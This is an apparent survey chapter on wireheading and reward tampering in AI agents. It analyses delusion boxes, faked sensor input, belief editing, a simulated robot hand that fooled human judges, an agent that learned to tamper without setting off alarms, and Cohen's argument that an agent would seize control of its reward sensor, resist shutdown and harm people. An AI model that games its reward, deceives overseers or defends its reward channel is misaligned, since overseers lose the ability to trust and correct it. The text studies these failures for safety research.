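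MONA's overseer scores the action the agent takes, so the agent still has an incentive to make her think too well of that action. Asking her to score a separately sampled action would help if the deception raised her opinion of every action equally. But an agent that misleads her about one particular action is self-aggrandizing, and the proof for decoupled approval does not cover that case.

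## Feeding the reward function false information

An agent can collect unearned reward by falsifying the reward function's input, without changing the function, its output or its training data. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination without going there, so it stops driving. The program that rewards arrival works as intended, but the position it receives is false. Yampolskiy calls this indirect wireheading and compares it to people's use of films, video games and pornography, which supply the sights and sounds of something desirable without the thing itself.

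### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave the problem its best-known form. A *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before it receives them. At each step, the agent sends out an ordinary action, which affects the world, and a small program $d_t$, which the box applies to the world's true output $o^e_t$. The agent then observes

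$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent doesn't know that the box exists and has to discover it by exploring.

Ring and Orseau considered four idealized agents that differ in what they maximize:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which arrives as part of the observation | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
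| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal early, as judged from its observations | Yes, to produce the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let $P$ be its estimate of the probability that there is a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would get in a world with a box if it didn't use it. Trying to use the box brings an expected reward of at least $P$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone brings at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that the agent gets the full reward of 1 in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

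$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work yields a reward of 0.2 per step, the threshold is 56 percent, and if it yields 0.9, the threshold is 91 percent. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch but does not prevent it, because the agent can become almost certain about the box by exploring.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less evidence. Its utility halves with every step it has to wait. If it can fake success in three steps but needs ten to achieve the goal, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{3-10}$, which is less than 1 percent.

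Only the knowledge-seeking agent has a reason to keep looking at the world, because it learns nothing about the world from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, but it would be little use for most tasks. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, it would push the objects around to see what happened, and would have no particular reason to leave the diamond in the goal area. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as informal arguments, not theorems, and their result about the knowledge-seeking agent strictly applies only to a version that already knows its environment.

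An agent that deludes itself can still act in the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, which blinds them, but the reinforcement-learning agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of the observation accurate. Once it has secured the maximum reward, it can lose that reward only if something changes its program. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simple case where the environment can overwrite the agent's code, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. They also note that a Gödel machine would use the delusion box. Its protection against rewriting its reward function doesn't prevent this, because the box falsifies the function's input and leaves the function unchanged.

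### Observations with adjustable parameters

Everitt and Hutter model input tampering by giving the observation its own parameters, $\Theta^O_t$, which describe how it relates to the state. In the simplest case, the reward function scores only the latest observation:

$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_t; \Theta_t).$$

The agent can now raise its reward by moving the diamond, through the path $A_1 \to S_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, or by changing how the diamond appears, through the path $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$.

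Some changes to $\Theta^O_t$ are harmless. For example, if the agent and the reward function share a camera, the image changes whenever the agent turns its head. Everitt and Hutter therefore assume that these parameters have an intended range, and define input tampering as pushing them outside that range.

The parameters describe how the observation relates to the *task-relevant features* of the state, such as the positions of the diamonds, and not to the state as a whole. This distinction matters when the agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the observation's relationship to the full state is unchanged. But the agent has broken the connection between diamonds in the goal area and diamonds in the image.

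The grid for this problem contains one diamond and one rock. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Each time the agent visits a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in one of the four visible positions. Another tile adds fake rocks. Everitt and Hutter compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, which stay in view wherever the agent goes. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear.

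An honest agent steps up and then right, which pushes the diamond into the goal area. Its observed and intended rewards are both 1 per step. A tampering agent visits the first tile four times and then walks to the goal area. If all four visible tiles are then part of the goal area, the reward function counts four diamonds and returns 4, although the intended reward is 0. The function still values diamonds correctly, since four real ones would be worth 4.

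*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) reports simulations of this kind. The agent was an approximation of AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans optimally with unlimited computing power. It moved around grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide, looking for tiles that dispensed reward. In one version, a blue tile replaced all later observations with images of gold, the most rewarding thing the agent could see. In another, the tile changed the observation function so that every location looked like gold. The agent went to the blue tile in both versions. Agents with limited computing power sometimes missed the opportunity, but those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. Because the researchers built the tile and made gold the most rewarding observation, the simulations confirm the model's logic more than they show how readily an agent would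 find such an opportunity in a less artificial setting.

### Shared and separate observations

In the grid, the agent and the reward function receive the same observation, so the agent can't feed false information to the function without also corrupting its own view. With four fake diamonds on the lens, the agent no longer sees the real diamond, the rock or the edge of the goal area. The diagram shows this drawback as a path from the observation through the agent's next action to a later reward, $O_t \to A_t \to R_{t+1}$. Accurate observations help the agent act well, so it has some reason to keep them accurate.

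The strength of that reason depends on how much the agent still needs to see. An agent that remembers the layout of the grid can walk to the goal area blind and then stand still. A self-driving car in traffic would lose much more by covering its cameras. But if the false observations provide everything the agent wants, it may have little use for true ones, which is why Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent accepts losing its view of the real environment.

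Even this restraint disappears when the agent and the reward function use separate observations. In the tabletop version of the grid, the robot might steer by a camera on its own body while the reward function uses the one above the goal area. The robot could then tape a picture over the overhead lens and still see the table clearly. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent is in a similar position because its reward is a separate part of its observation, which it can falsify without changing the rest.

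A designer could therefore weaken the incentive by making the agent and the reward function share a camera. But the reward function would then receive images only of what the agent chose to look at. A fixed overhead camera shows more reliably whether the diamond is in the goal area, as long as nobody tampers with the camera.

### Rewarding the whole history

The reward function in the grid can't distinguish a diamond from a picture of one if it receives only a single image. It would have more information if it received the *history*, the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, calls maximizing a function of the history "observation-utility maximization". He argues that tampering with a sensor leaves evidence in the history. The agent has to do something to its sensor before the false observations begin, and a function that scores the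 whole sequence can give a low score to histories in which that happens. In the grid, four diamonds appear directly after four visits to the taping tile. A reward function that keeps track of the agent's moves could subtract those four diamonds.

Everitt and Hutter prove that a history-based reward function can always prevent input tampering if some deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, reliably performs the task. The function compares each action in the history with the action this policy would have taken and gives reward until the two differ, so the agent gets the most reward by following the policy exactly. In the grid, the function would give reward only if the agent stepped up, stepped right and then stayed there.

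The proof requires the designer to already know the solution. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that programming the policy directly would usually be easier than writing a reward function that rewards only that policy. A useful reward function has to reward a finished task however the agent completed it, while distinguishing real success from false success in histories the designer never imagined. Subtracting the fake diamonds is easy only because the grid's designer knows which tile produces them.

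The evidence may also be too weak. The history contains the agent's commands and observations, not their full effects on the world. Suppose the tabletop robot pushes stones out of its way hundreds of times, and one stone ends up blocking a camera. The history records the same command for that push as for the others, and if the robot was facing away from the camera, it may contain no sign that this push was different. *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the general objection to a version of AIXI that replaces reward with a utility function of the whole history. The function still depends only on what the agent can see, so the agent can still gain by arranging to see good things.

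Dewey's argument therefore works for tampering that the designer can recognize from the agent's own records, but those records offer no protection if the agent replaces the reward function that evaluates them.

### Rewarding the agent's estimate of the world

To plan, an agent combines its past observations and actions into an estimate of the current state, including the parts it can't currently see. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that utility should depend on this estimate. He uses the example of his dogs, whose happiness is one of his motives. They are out of sight, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he judges how happy they are from this belief. Watching a film changes what he sees and hears without changing what he believes about the dogs.

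Everitt and Hutter call this *belief-based reward*. A predictive model turns the history into a belief state $B_t$, for instance a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, and the reward function scores the belief state:

$$R_t = R(B_t; \Theta_t).$$

Observations now affect the reward only by changing what the agent believes. In the grid, an agent that has visited the taping tile four times and sees four diamonds can work out that they are pictures. It still believes that the goal area is empty, so its reward is 0. To work this out, it has to consider its actions as well as its observations. Hibbard stresses that utility must depend on both, because an agent that ignored its actions could not foresee that some of them would stop it from observing the world.

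Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that receives negative reward for seeing dirt and zero for seeing none. This robot can avoid all penalties by closing its eyes. If its reward instead depends on how much dirt it believes there is, closing its eyes doesn't help, because this gives it no evidence that the dirt is gone.

Suppose the robot assigns a 70 percent probability to the next room being clean, and its reward equals that probability. With its eyes closed, it gets 0.7. If it looks, it has a 70 percent chance of finding a clean room and getting 1, and a 30 percent chance of finding dirt and getting 0. The average is also 0.7, so the robot gains nothing by closing its eyes. Looking is better if the robot can clean up any dirt it finds.

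This balance depends on making the reward proportional to the probability. The table shows what happens under two other rules, assuming that the robot can't clean the room:

| Rule for the reward | Eyes closed | Looks |
|---|---|---|
| The probability that the room is clean | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 if the probability is above 50%, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 1 if the probability is above 95%, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.7 |

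Under the second rule, the robot prefers not to know, even though its beliefs are undistorted. Hibbard's formula avoids this because it averages the utilities of the possible states, weighted by probability, as in the first row. Everitt and Hutter point out that a reward function can instead give reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task. This approach resembles the last row and encourages the agent to look.

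Hibbard works through two small examples, the simpler of which amounts to a guessing game. A hidden variable is either true or false. It keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random. At each step, the agent guesses the next value and gets a utility of 1 if it is right. It can normally observe the variable, but it can also replace the observation with anything it likes. An agent that keeps watching is certain of three guesses in four and has an even chance on the other, so its average utility is

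$$\tfrac{3}{4}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.875.$$

If an agent whose utility depends on the variable permanently replaces its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages a utility of 0.5. It could average 1 if its utility depended on the observation instead, by making every observation match its last guess.

The agent in this game needs to know the hidden value to do well, so it has an especially strong reason to keep observing. Hibbard acknowledges that he gives examples, not a proof for a broad class of agents. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without observing, so it would no longer place extra value on observation. Using the delusion box would then neither harm nor benefit it.

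### Beliefs about the right things

Belief-based reward works only if the agent's beliefs represent progress on the task. Agents usually learn their predictive model by predicting future observations, and this training gives the model no incentive to track anything that will never affect an observation. In the grid, tracking the real diamond helps prediction because the agent can clear its view by adding a fifth fake, after which the diamond may come back into sight. If the pictures were permanent and covered the whole view, the diamond's position would not affect any later observation, and a model trained further under those conditions could stop representing it.

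Some goals concern things the agent will never observe. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity and cares about effects she does not perceive. It develops a theory for agents whose reward is not a function of their observation history and proves an upper bound on their regret.

The model may also represent the diamond but be wrong about it. An agent's first visits to the taping tile fit two explanations: the tile creates diamonds, or it creates pictures of them. The agent can tell which is right by walking away, because a picture on its lens will stay in view. If it settles on the wrong explanation before then, it will believe that it has made diamonds, and a belief-based reward function will reward it as if it had.

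In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard responds to worries about inaccurate models by arguing that an agent with such a model will have serious problems much simpler than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is true of errors that interfere with ordinary tasks, and designers would probably notice those in testing. The argument is less reassuring when a model is accurate almost everywhere but wrong about one thing that matters for the reward, because the agent would seem competent while it pursued a mistake.

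The reward function also has to read the agent's beliefs. A designer must specify the goal before the agent has learned its model of the world, when nobody knows how the model will represent a diamond. Hibbard suggests writing a description that an algorithm later matches to something in the learned model. In one of his examples, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent must recognize both John Smith and his health. The description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists but does not say how it would work.

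A reward function based on the agent's beliefs may misread them when the predictive model is a neural network, because the belief state is then a long list of unlabeled numbers. The agent can collect reward by getting into a belief state that the function wrongly scores as success. Everitt and Hutter class this as gaming, because the agent's beliefs are accurate and the fault is in the reward function. They add that a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a history-based reward function can capture any task that a belief-based one can. Beliefs are more practical to use, though, because the agent has already done much of the work of interpreting the history.

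### Tampering with beliefs

Even a reward function that reads an agent's beliefs correctly will fail if the way the agent represents them changes. In Everitt and Hutter's example, an agent is 90 percent confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model represents this as (0.9, 0.1), but another lists the states in the opposite order and represents it as (0.1, 0.9).

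Suppose state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward function simply returns the first number. The table shows the reward for each belief under the two models:

| Belief | Reward with the first model | Reward with the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% confident that the diamond is in the goal area | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 90% confident that it is outside | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the second model replaces the first, the agent starts to keep the diamond out of the goal area, even though the grid hasn't changed and both models are equally accurate. The agent might make such a change deliberately. Yampolskiy warns that a clever agent could change how it represents the world to disable part of its reward mechanism. But ordinary further training can also rearrange a model's internal representation unintentionally.

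Because a new model can change the agent's objective, the two ways of planning for a changed reward function apply here too. A TI-considering agent may try to preserve its predictive model, or to match every change to the model with a corresponding change to the reward function. If it only preserves the model, it may resist further training and keep the model's errors. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present model will stay in use. Everitt and Hutter argue that it has no instrumental goal to influence later models, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. This removes the incentive to tamper but does not repair the reward function after ordinary training has reversed the numbers, so the designer still has to check that the function reads the new model correctly.

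Majha and colleagues describe two ways an agent can tamper directly with its beliefs. If the cleaning robot stores its belief about the room in memory, it can overwrite that belief with whichever belief earns the most reward. It can also replace the code that updates its beliefs with code that treats every observation as proof of a clean room, which corrupts every later belief instead of changing one belief once. They consider whether an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule would be immune, and leave the question open. The rule determines what the robot should conclude from its observations, but it can't stop the robot from editing the memory where the conclusion is stored. Their simulations covered tampering with rewards and observations but not with beliefs.

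Whether the robot gains from such an edit depends on which belief determines the score. Suppose its present model gives a 20 percent chance that the room is clean, and it considers changing its memory to read 100 percent. If it maximizes the reward it will actually receive, the edit raises its score from 0.2 to 1. If it uses its present model to predict the state of the room after the edit, the chance that the room is clean is still 20 percent, so the score stays at 0.2. Everitt and Hutter's belief-based agents plan in the second way, which extends current-reward-function optimization from the reward function to the predictive model. A model-free agent can't plan this way. If it once happened to overwrite the stored belief and received a reward of 1, it would learn to do so again.

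## Physically manipulating sensors and what they see

An agent that can act in the physical world can give the reward function false information without access to code or memory. It can break a camera, put something in front of it, or turn it away. In Everitt and Hutter's model, this *sensor manipulation* raises the reward through the same path in the diagram as swapping an image file, since taping a picture over the lens also changes how the observation relates to the task. Software defenses don't stop the physical form, however. If a camera signs every image with a secret key, the computer can reject a swapped file, but a picture the camera takes of a photograph of a diamond still carries a valid signature.

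### Disabling, arranging and pointing

An agent can manipulate its sensor input by altering the sensors, altering the scene in front of them, or choosing where to point them. In a hypothetical example from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 paper, a surveillance agent rewarded for less crime short-circuits its cameras so that no crime appears. A robot can alter the scene by holding a photograph of a diamond in front of the lens. Everitt and Hutter also describe a factory robot that sticks up colored tape in a pattern that makes its reward function register a finished task, an idea they took from altered stop signs designed to fool self-driving cars. A vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no dirt can point its sensors at the clean parts of the room.

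In 2018, Everitt and Hutter described corrupted observations as the result of manipulating a sensor's hardware or software, and classed looking away as merely misleading. They listed the tape under corruption, although it alters no sensor. A definition based on a broken device fits only the surveillance agent. The 2021 definition by Everitt and Hutter, which relies on task-relevant features, covers more. A footnote suggests how to apply it: change such a feature and see what happens to the reward function's input. Applied to the four cases, this gives:

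| What the agent does | Does the sensor work? | Would the image change if the relevant fact changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Short-circuits the cameras | No | No |
| Holds a photograph over the lens | Yes | No |
| Sticks tape near an unfinished part | Yes | Yes |
| Points the camera away from the dirt | Yes | No |

The tape differs from the photograph because it leaves the part in view. The image still shows that the part is unfinished, but the reward function scores it incorrectly. That makes the tape closer to gaming, and a better-trained reward function could fix the problem. But no reward function can determine where the real diamond is from an image that shows only a photograph.

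Looking away is the hardest case to define. Everitt and Hutter allow some normal variation in how a robot's observations relate to its surroundings, since it has to turn its camera to work. Suppose a room has ten areas, three of them dirty, and the robot sees one area at a time and loses a point whenever it sees dirt. If it looks at all the areas equally often, it averages −0.3 per step. If it keeps looking at a clean area, it gets 0. A robot that wasn't tampering would also see that area at times, so limiting the permitted views at each step would not exclude this behavior. The designer would have to require the robot to cover the whole room.

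The reward also determines which manipulation is worthwhile. Blinding a camera helps an agent that earns reward for the absence of something, such as crime or dirt. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a black image contains no diamonds and earns nothing, so the agent has to fake a diamond. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a cleaning robot rewarded for cleaning up messes, instead of for seeing none, may make messes in order to clean them. The robot would then be gaming its reward without tampering with its sensors.

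### The hand in front of the object

The best-known real case of an agent arranging a scene took place in a simulator. OpenAI and DeepMind trained robots there with a reward model that learned from human judges' choices between pairs of short clips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned instead to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on camera. The researchers addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

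The camera worked and the judges answered honestly, but a flat image from one direction doesn't show whether a hand is around an object or in front of it. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results in machine learning, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) also blame the judges' single viewpoint.

The robot acted on the scene, but its reward was corrupted through the feedback, because the judges' mistaken choices trained the reward model to give high reward to the wrong pose. The case can therefore be classified under either of two routes, by what the agent did or by which part of the reward process went wrong. Protecting the stored judgments would not have helped, since they correctly recorded what the judges thought.

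The deceptive pose only had to look better than the robot's other failures for training to reinforce it. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the robot had any concept of a judge or a camera.

### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A recent experiment shows how this kind of selection works, and includes tests on a physical robot. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. Training made the arm open the middle drawer more often, but it also made it open the upper drawer more often instead. The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real arm, without further training. The table shows the results of 120 trials for each row:

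| Training | Opened the middle drawer | Failed and opened the upper one |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Actual task completion, from the simulator | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's score on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Two ordinary checks would have missed the problem, because the success rate rose and Robometer seemed accurate. In simulation, Robometer scored a success by the starting policy higher than a failure by the same policy about 85 percent of the time. When the failure was opening the upper drawer, this fell to 54 percent, little better than chance. The overall figure was higher because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognize.

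Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the starting probability of an execution $x$ and $r(x)$ its score, the ideal trained policy is

$$\pi^*(x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(x)\, e^{\,r(x)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets training move the policy further. In simulation, the arm started with 17 percent successes, 14 percent wrong drawers and 69 percent other failures. Suppose, for illustration, that these score 0.7, 0.65 and 0.2, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The ideal policy then has about 31 percent successes, 23 percent wrong drawers and 46 percent other failures. Wrong drawers become more common even though successes score higher, because both replace failures that score much lower. A hand held in front of an object would spread in the same way if it scored better than a clumsy attempt to grasp.

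The drawer case is gaming rather than sensor manipulation, because the arm didn't interfere with the cameras and the images clearly showed which drawer was open. The agent in the *MONA* experiment comes closer, since it pushes a block into a camera's line of sight, but it acts in a toy simulation.

The corrected images in the last row of the table show each scene redrawn with every object the instruction doesn't name back in its original place, so an open upper drawer earns no reward. The same correction should remove a stone or photograph that a robot had moved in front of the lens, but it would not remove the robot's own hand.

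### The box and the camera

Cohen and colleagues argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would come to manipulate its sensors through planning, not just trial and error. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures, without error, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera points at the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as reward.

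As in the diamond example, two models fit all the agent's past rewards. In the *distal* model, the reward is the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model, it is the number the camera records. The agent can test which model is right by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model.

Cohen's conclusion depends on six assumptions:

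1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so recognizes when information is worth its cost.
3. It has no strong initial bias toward the distal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. An agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably gain lasting control over its reward.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

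A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step, and the test takes five steps that earn nothing. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then hold up a 1 for the remaining steps. The test costs 3 in lost reward and may gain 0.4 at each later step. With $N$ steps left and a probability $p$ that the proximal model is right, testing is worthwhile when

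$$0.4\,p\,(N-5) > 3.$$

The agent needs more than 755 steps if $p$ is 1 percent, and about 7.5 billion if $p$ is one in a billion. An agent that maximizes only its next five rewards never runs the test, which is why Cohen regards short-sighted agents as a possible solution.

The last two assumptions make the trick with paper catastrophic. If the agent just held up a 1, people would notice and switch it off, so it could expect more reward by first making sure that nobody could interfere. Cohen argues that it would devote all available resources to protecting the camera, including those that people need to grow food. When his interviewers ask why it wouldn't simply overwrite the memory that stores its reward, he replies that it would then have to protect the computer for the same reason. The danger he describes therefore applies to any point in the reward process that the agent can reach, not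 just the sensor.

### Objections to the argument

One objection is that a trained agent may not want reward. The interviewers cite Alex Turner's post *Reward is not the optimization target* and compare training to dog breeding. A breeder who keeps choosing the best-performing dog will get dogs that perform well, but the dogs never learn that they are being selected. Training may likewise select agents that do the task without making them want reward.

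Cohen answers that some tasks can't be done this way. An agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games must work out what counts as success in each one, using the score as evidence. He also finds it implausible that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

This is a good reply for agents that have to learn new goals. It is weaker for an agent with one fixed task, and Cohen accepts that such an agent may need no model of reward at all. Even in the video games, an agent could use the score as evidence of success without taking the score to be success. Whether it does so depends on its initial bias between the two models, the subject of the third assumption. Cohen grants that this assumption probably fails for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler model than one that includes a planet with a computer that checks who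 won. He expects the difference in simplicity to be small for an agent that already has to understand cameras and computers to do its job. How strongly training biases real agents toward one model or the other is an empirical question that the argument doesn't settle.

The interviewers also suggest showing the agent the paper during training and telling it that this reward doesn't count. But the designers need a signal for this, such as a button. The proximal model can then become "the reward is what the camera records, unless someone presses the button", which also fits the new data. Cohen thinks many such complications might make the proximal model too unwieldy for an agent to consider, and would like to see researchers try it.

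He doubts that less capable agents would tamper on a smaller scale, because people would switch off any agent whose behavior looked bad. The simulated hand is a counterexample to the general claim, because its behavior looked good. An agent that learns by trial and error also might not foresee being switched off, so the threat of it may not deter the agent.

### Protecting the sensors

Designers can enclose a cable or a computer, but a camera has to remain exposed to whatever it measures. The space in front of the lens must be open to the diamond, so a photograph of the diamond can be put there too. When Cohen's interviewers propose tamper-proof wires and a shielded enclosure, he replies that interfering is already very hard in his scenario, and that the agent he has in mind would still manage it.

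For weaker agents, it helps to give the reward function its own sensor. A fixed camera that covers the whole room would record all three dirty areas wherever the vacuum-cleaning robot looked. But the robot has more incentive to block a separate camera, like the overhead one in the tabletop grid, than its own. The separate camera therefore needs to be out of reach of the robot and anything it can throw or stack.

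Several cameras are harder to fool than one if no single act fools them all. Three lenses side by side are no better than one if the same sheet of paper covers them. Suppose the cameras are far apart, and a robot with 50 steps left earns 0.2 per step by doing its task. It needs four unrewarded steps to fool each camera, and once it has fooled enough of them it earns 1 per step. Fooling $n$ cameras earns a total of $50 - 4n$, compared with 10 for doing the task, so tampering is worthwhile whenever $n$ is below ten. If the reward depends on what a majority of the cameras show, the robot must fool ten only when there are at least 19. With 500 steps left, the break-even point rises from ten fooled cameras to 100. The reward function could require all the cameras to agree, but then a robot that doesn't tamper would lose reward to camera faults more often. With ten cameras that each fail independently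 1 percent of the time, it would lose reward on almost 10 percent of steps.

A few sensors of different kinds can be harder to fool than many of the same kind. A scale under the goal area would register no weight for a photograph of a diamond, so the robot would also have to add a stone of the right weight. The white lines in OpenAI's simulator similarly added information about depth that the deceptive pose didn't falsify.

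A person can be another independent check. Everitt and Hutter (2018) consider an agent that controls its reward model's observations but not the feedback that trains it. A person who sees that the agent is doing nothing useful can teach the model to give the faked scene a low reward. The agent then has to do some work or find a new way to fake success. They call this an imperfect defense whose success depends on how fast the model learns and how easily the agent finds new fakes. The person also needs her own view of the scene. OpenAI's judges saw only what the camera showed, so their feedback reinforced the deception.

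Seals and alarms can reveal that someone has opened or moved a camera, but not that a stone is in front of the lens or that a robot has looked away. Penalizing the agent whenever an alarm goes off may also teach it to tamper without setting off the alarm. An agent in the REALab simulator learned to do this by moving blocks a little at a time.

An inspection that does not affect the reward avoids this problem, because training does not reward the agent for fooling it. Luo and colleagues found the wrong-drawer openings this way, by checking the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts, which Robometer never received. But if designers train the agent on the results of such inspections, the instruments become part of the reward process, and the agent can earn reward by fooling them too.

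## How published taxonomies divide the routes

In 2018, Everitt and Hutter classed the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object as a case of misleading human observation. In August 2019, they classed it as tampering with the reward function's input. They had no new information about the robot, but the 2018 paper has a separate category for what a human judge sees, and the 2019 list does not. Other authors have sorted the routes by scenario, by motive or by the assumption that fails, and they use "wireheading" for anything from overwriting one number to all of the routes.

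### Eight scenarios and an illusion

Yampolskiy uses "wireheading" broadly to mean getting a reward without the productive behavior that should earn it. His examples from human life include counterfeit money, paid product reviews and cheating at school. Some students bribe their teachers, some break into the school's computers to change their grades, and some copy from better students. A bribe corrupts the person who judges the work, a break-in overwrites the result, and copying gives an honest teacher false information about what the student knows. Yampolskiy lists all three together because in each case the student gets a good grade without learning anything.

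For machines, he describes eight scenarios. They sort roughly as follows:

| Scenario | What the machine does | Route or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct stimulation | Sets off its reward circuit without anyone pressing the reward button | Overwriting the output |
| Easier goal | Starts rewarding things that would happen anyway | Changing the function |
| Reward inflation | Gives itself a million points for an action that used to earn one | Changing the function |
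| Changing human desires | Alters people so that they are happy with the world as it is | Feedback tampering or gaming |
| Ontological crisis | Adopts a new picture of the world that its reward function doesn't fit | Accident or tampering with beliefs |
| Infinite loop | Repeats a simple action that brings immediate reward | Gaming |
| Resource overconsumption | Turns the matter of the universe into memory for an ever larger number | Consequence |
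| Killing people | Removes anyone who might interfere with its reward | Consequence |

Any route can lead the agent to seize resources and kill people, as in Cohen's argument about the box and the camera. The memory scenario also requires a reward with no upper limit. If the reward can't exceed 1, the agent gains nothing from extra memory to store a larger number, though it might still use a great deal of matter to protect the reward it has.

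Changing human desires is harder to classify. It is tampering if people are part of the process that computes the reward, and gaming if they are only the subject of the task. If people's approval trains the agent's reward model, changing their desires corrupts the feedback. But if the designer wrote a reward function that correctly measures human happiness, an agent that drugs everyone exploits a badly chosen goal, and the reward process still works as written.

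Reward inflation doesn't change which plans are best if the machine multiplies every reward by the same amount, such as 100. Yampolskiy is concerned about a machine that spends all its time raising the numbers, and about changes to the relative value of different actions. For example, if tidying earns 2 points and sorting earns 1, multiplying only the reward for sorting by ten makes the machine neglect tidying.

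Yampolskiy treats sensory illusion separately, as "indirect" wireheading, because the agent changes its sensory input by changing its surroundings. He adds that a machine could modify its memory, program, world model or any other component. His list of scenarios gives a good sense of how much could go wrong, but he doesn't arrange it by component, so it is less useful to an engineer who has to decide which part to protect.

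### A question for every part

The 2018 paper by Everitt and Hutter supplies that arrangement. Its top category is misalignment, which they define as the expected difference between the agent's utility $\tilde u$ and the designer's utility $\dot u$ on a common scale, given how the agent actually behaves. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\dot u] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\tilde u] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tilde u-\dot u|\,\big].$$

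If the agent averages 0.9 by its own measure and the gap averages 0.7, the designer can count on an average of at least 0.2. The actual average may be higher, because a misaligned agent may still do useful things. Everitt and Hutter think most present-day systems do, because their limited intelligence keeps them from fully exploiting poor reward functions.

The definition counts the gap whatever its cause, much as the corrupt-reward decision process merges all routes into a single corruption function. To separate the causes, Everitt and Hutter draw a causal graph that includes everything the agent can influence, and then go through it node by node. Some nodes are functions, such as the reward function. For these they consider two questions:

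- Could the designer have misspecified the function, or could something mislead it?
- Could the agent's actions or another cause modify it?

The other nodes are signals and states, such as the reward signal. For these nodes, the questions are whether the signal could be misleading and whether anything could inappropriately modify it.

Two cases from the paper show the difference between misspecifying a reward function and modifying it. In the video game Road Runner, an agent that had to flee a pursuer learned to get killed at the end of the first level to avoid playing the harder second one. The designers had misspecified the reward. By contrast, a self-improving system that introduces a subtle error into its reward function has modified it, even if by accident.

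The number of places to check depends on how the designer produces the reward. Everitt and Hutter go through three setups:

| Source of the reward | Parts the agent might corrupt |
|---|---|
| A program fixed before launch | Reward signal, reward function, observation |
| A person with a remote control | Reward signal, person, person's observation |
| A reward model that a person keeps training | Reward signal, reward model, agent's observation, training data, person, person's observation |

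A design can have more routes to tampering without being more dangerous. Everitt and Hutter prefer the setup with a reward model, even though it has the most parts that can fail, because the person can correct a wrong reward function and the agent can still use the function to evaluate imagined futures.

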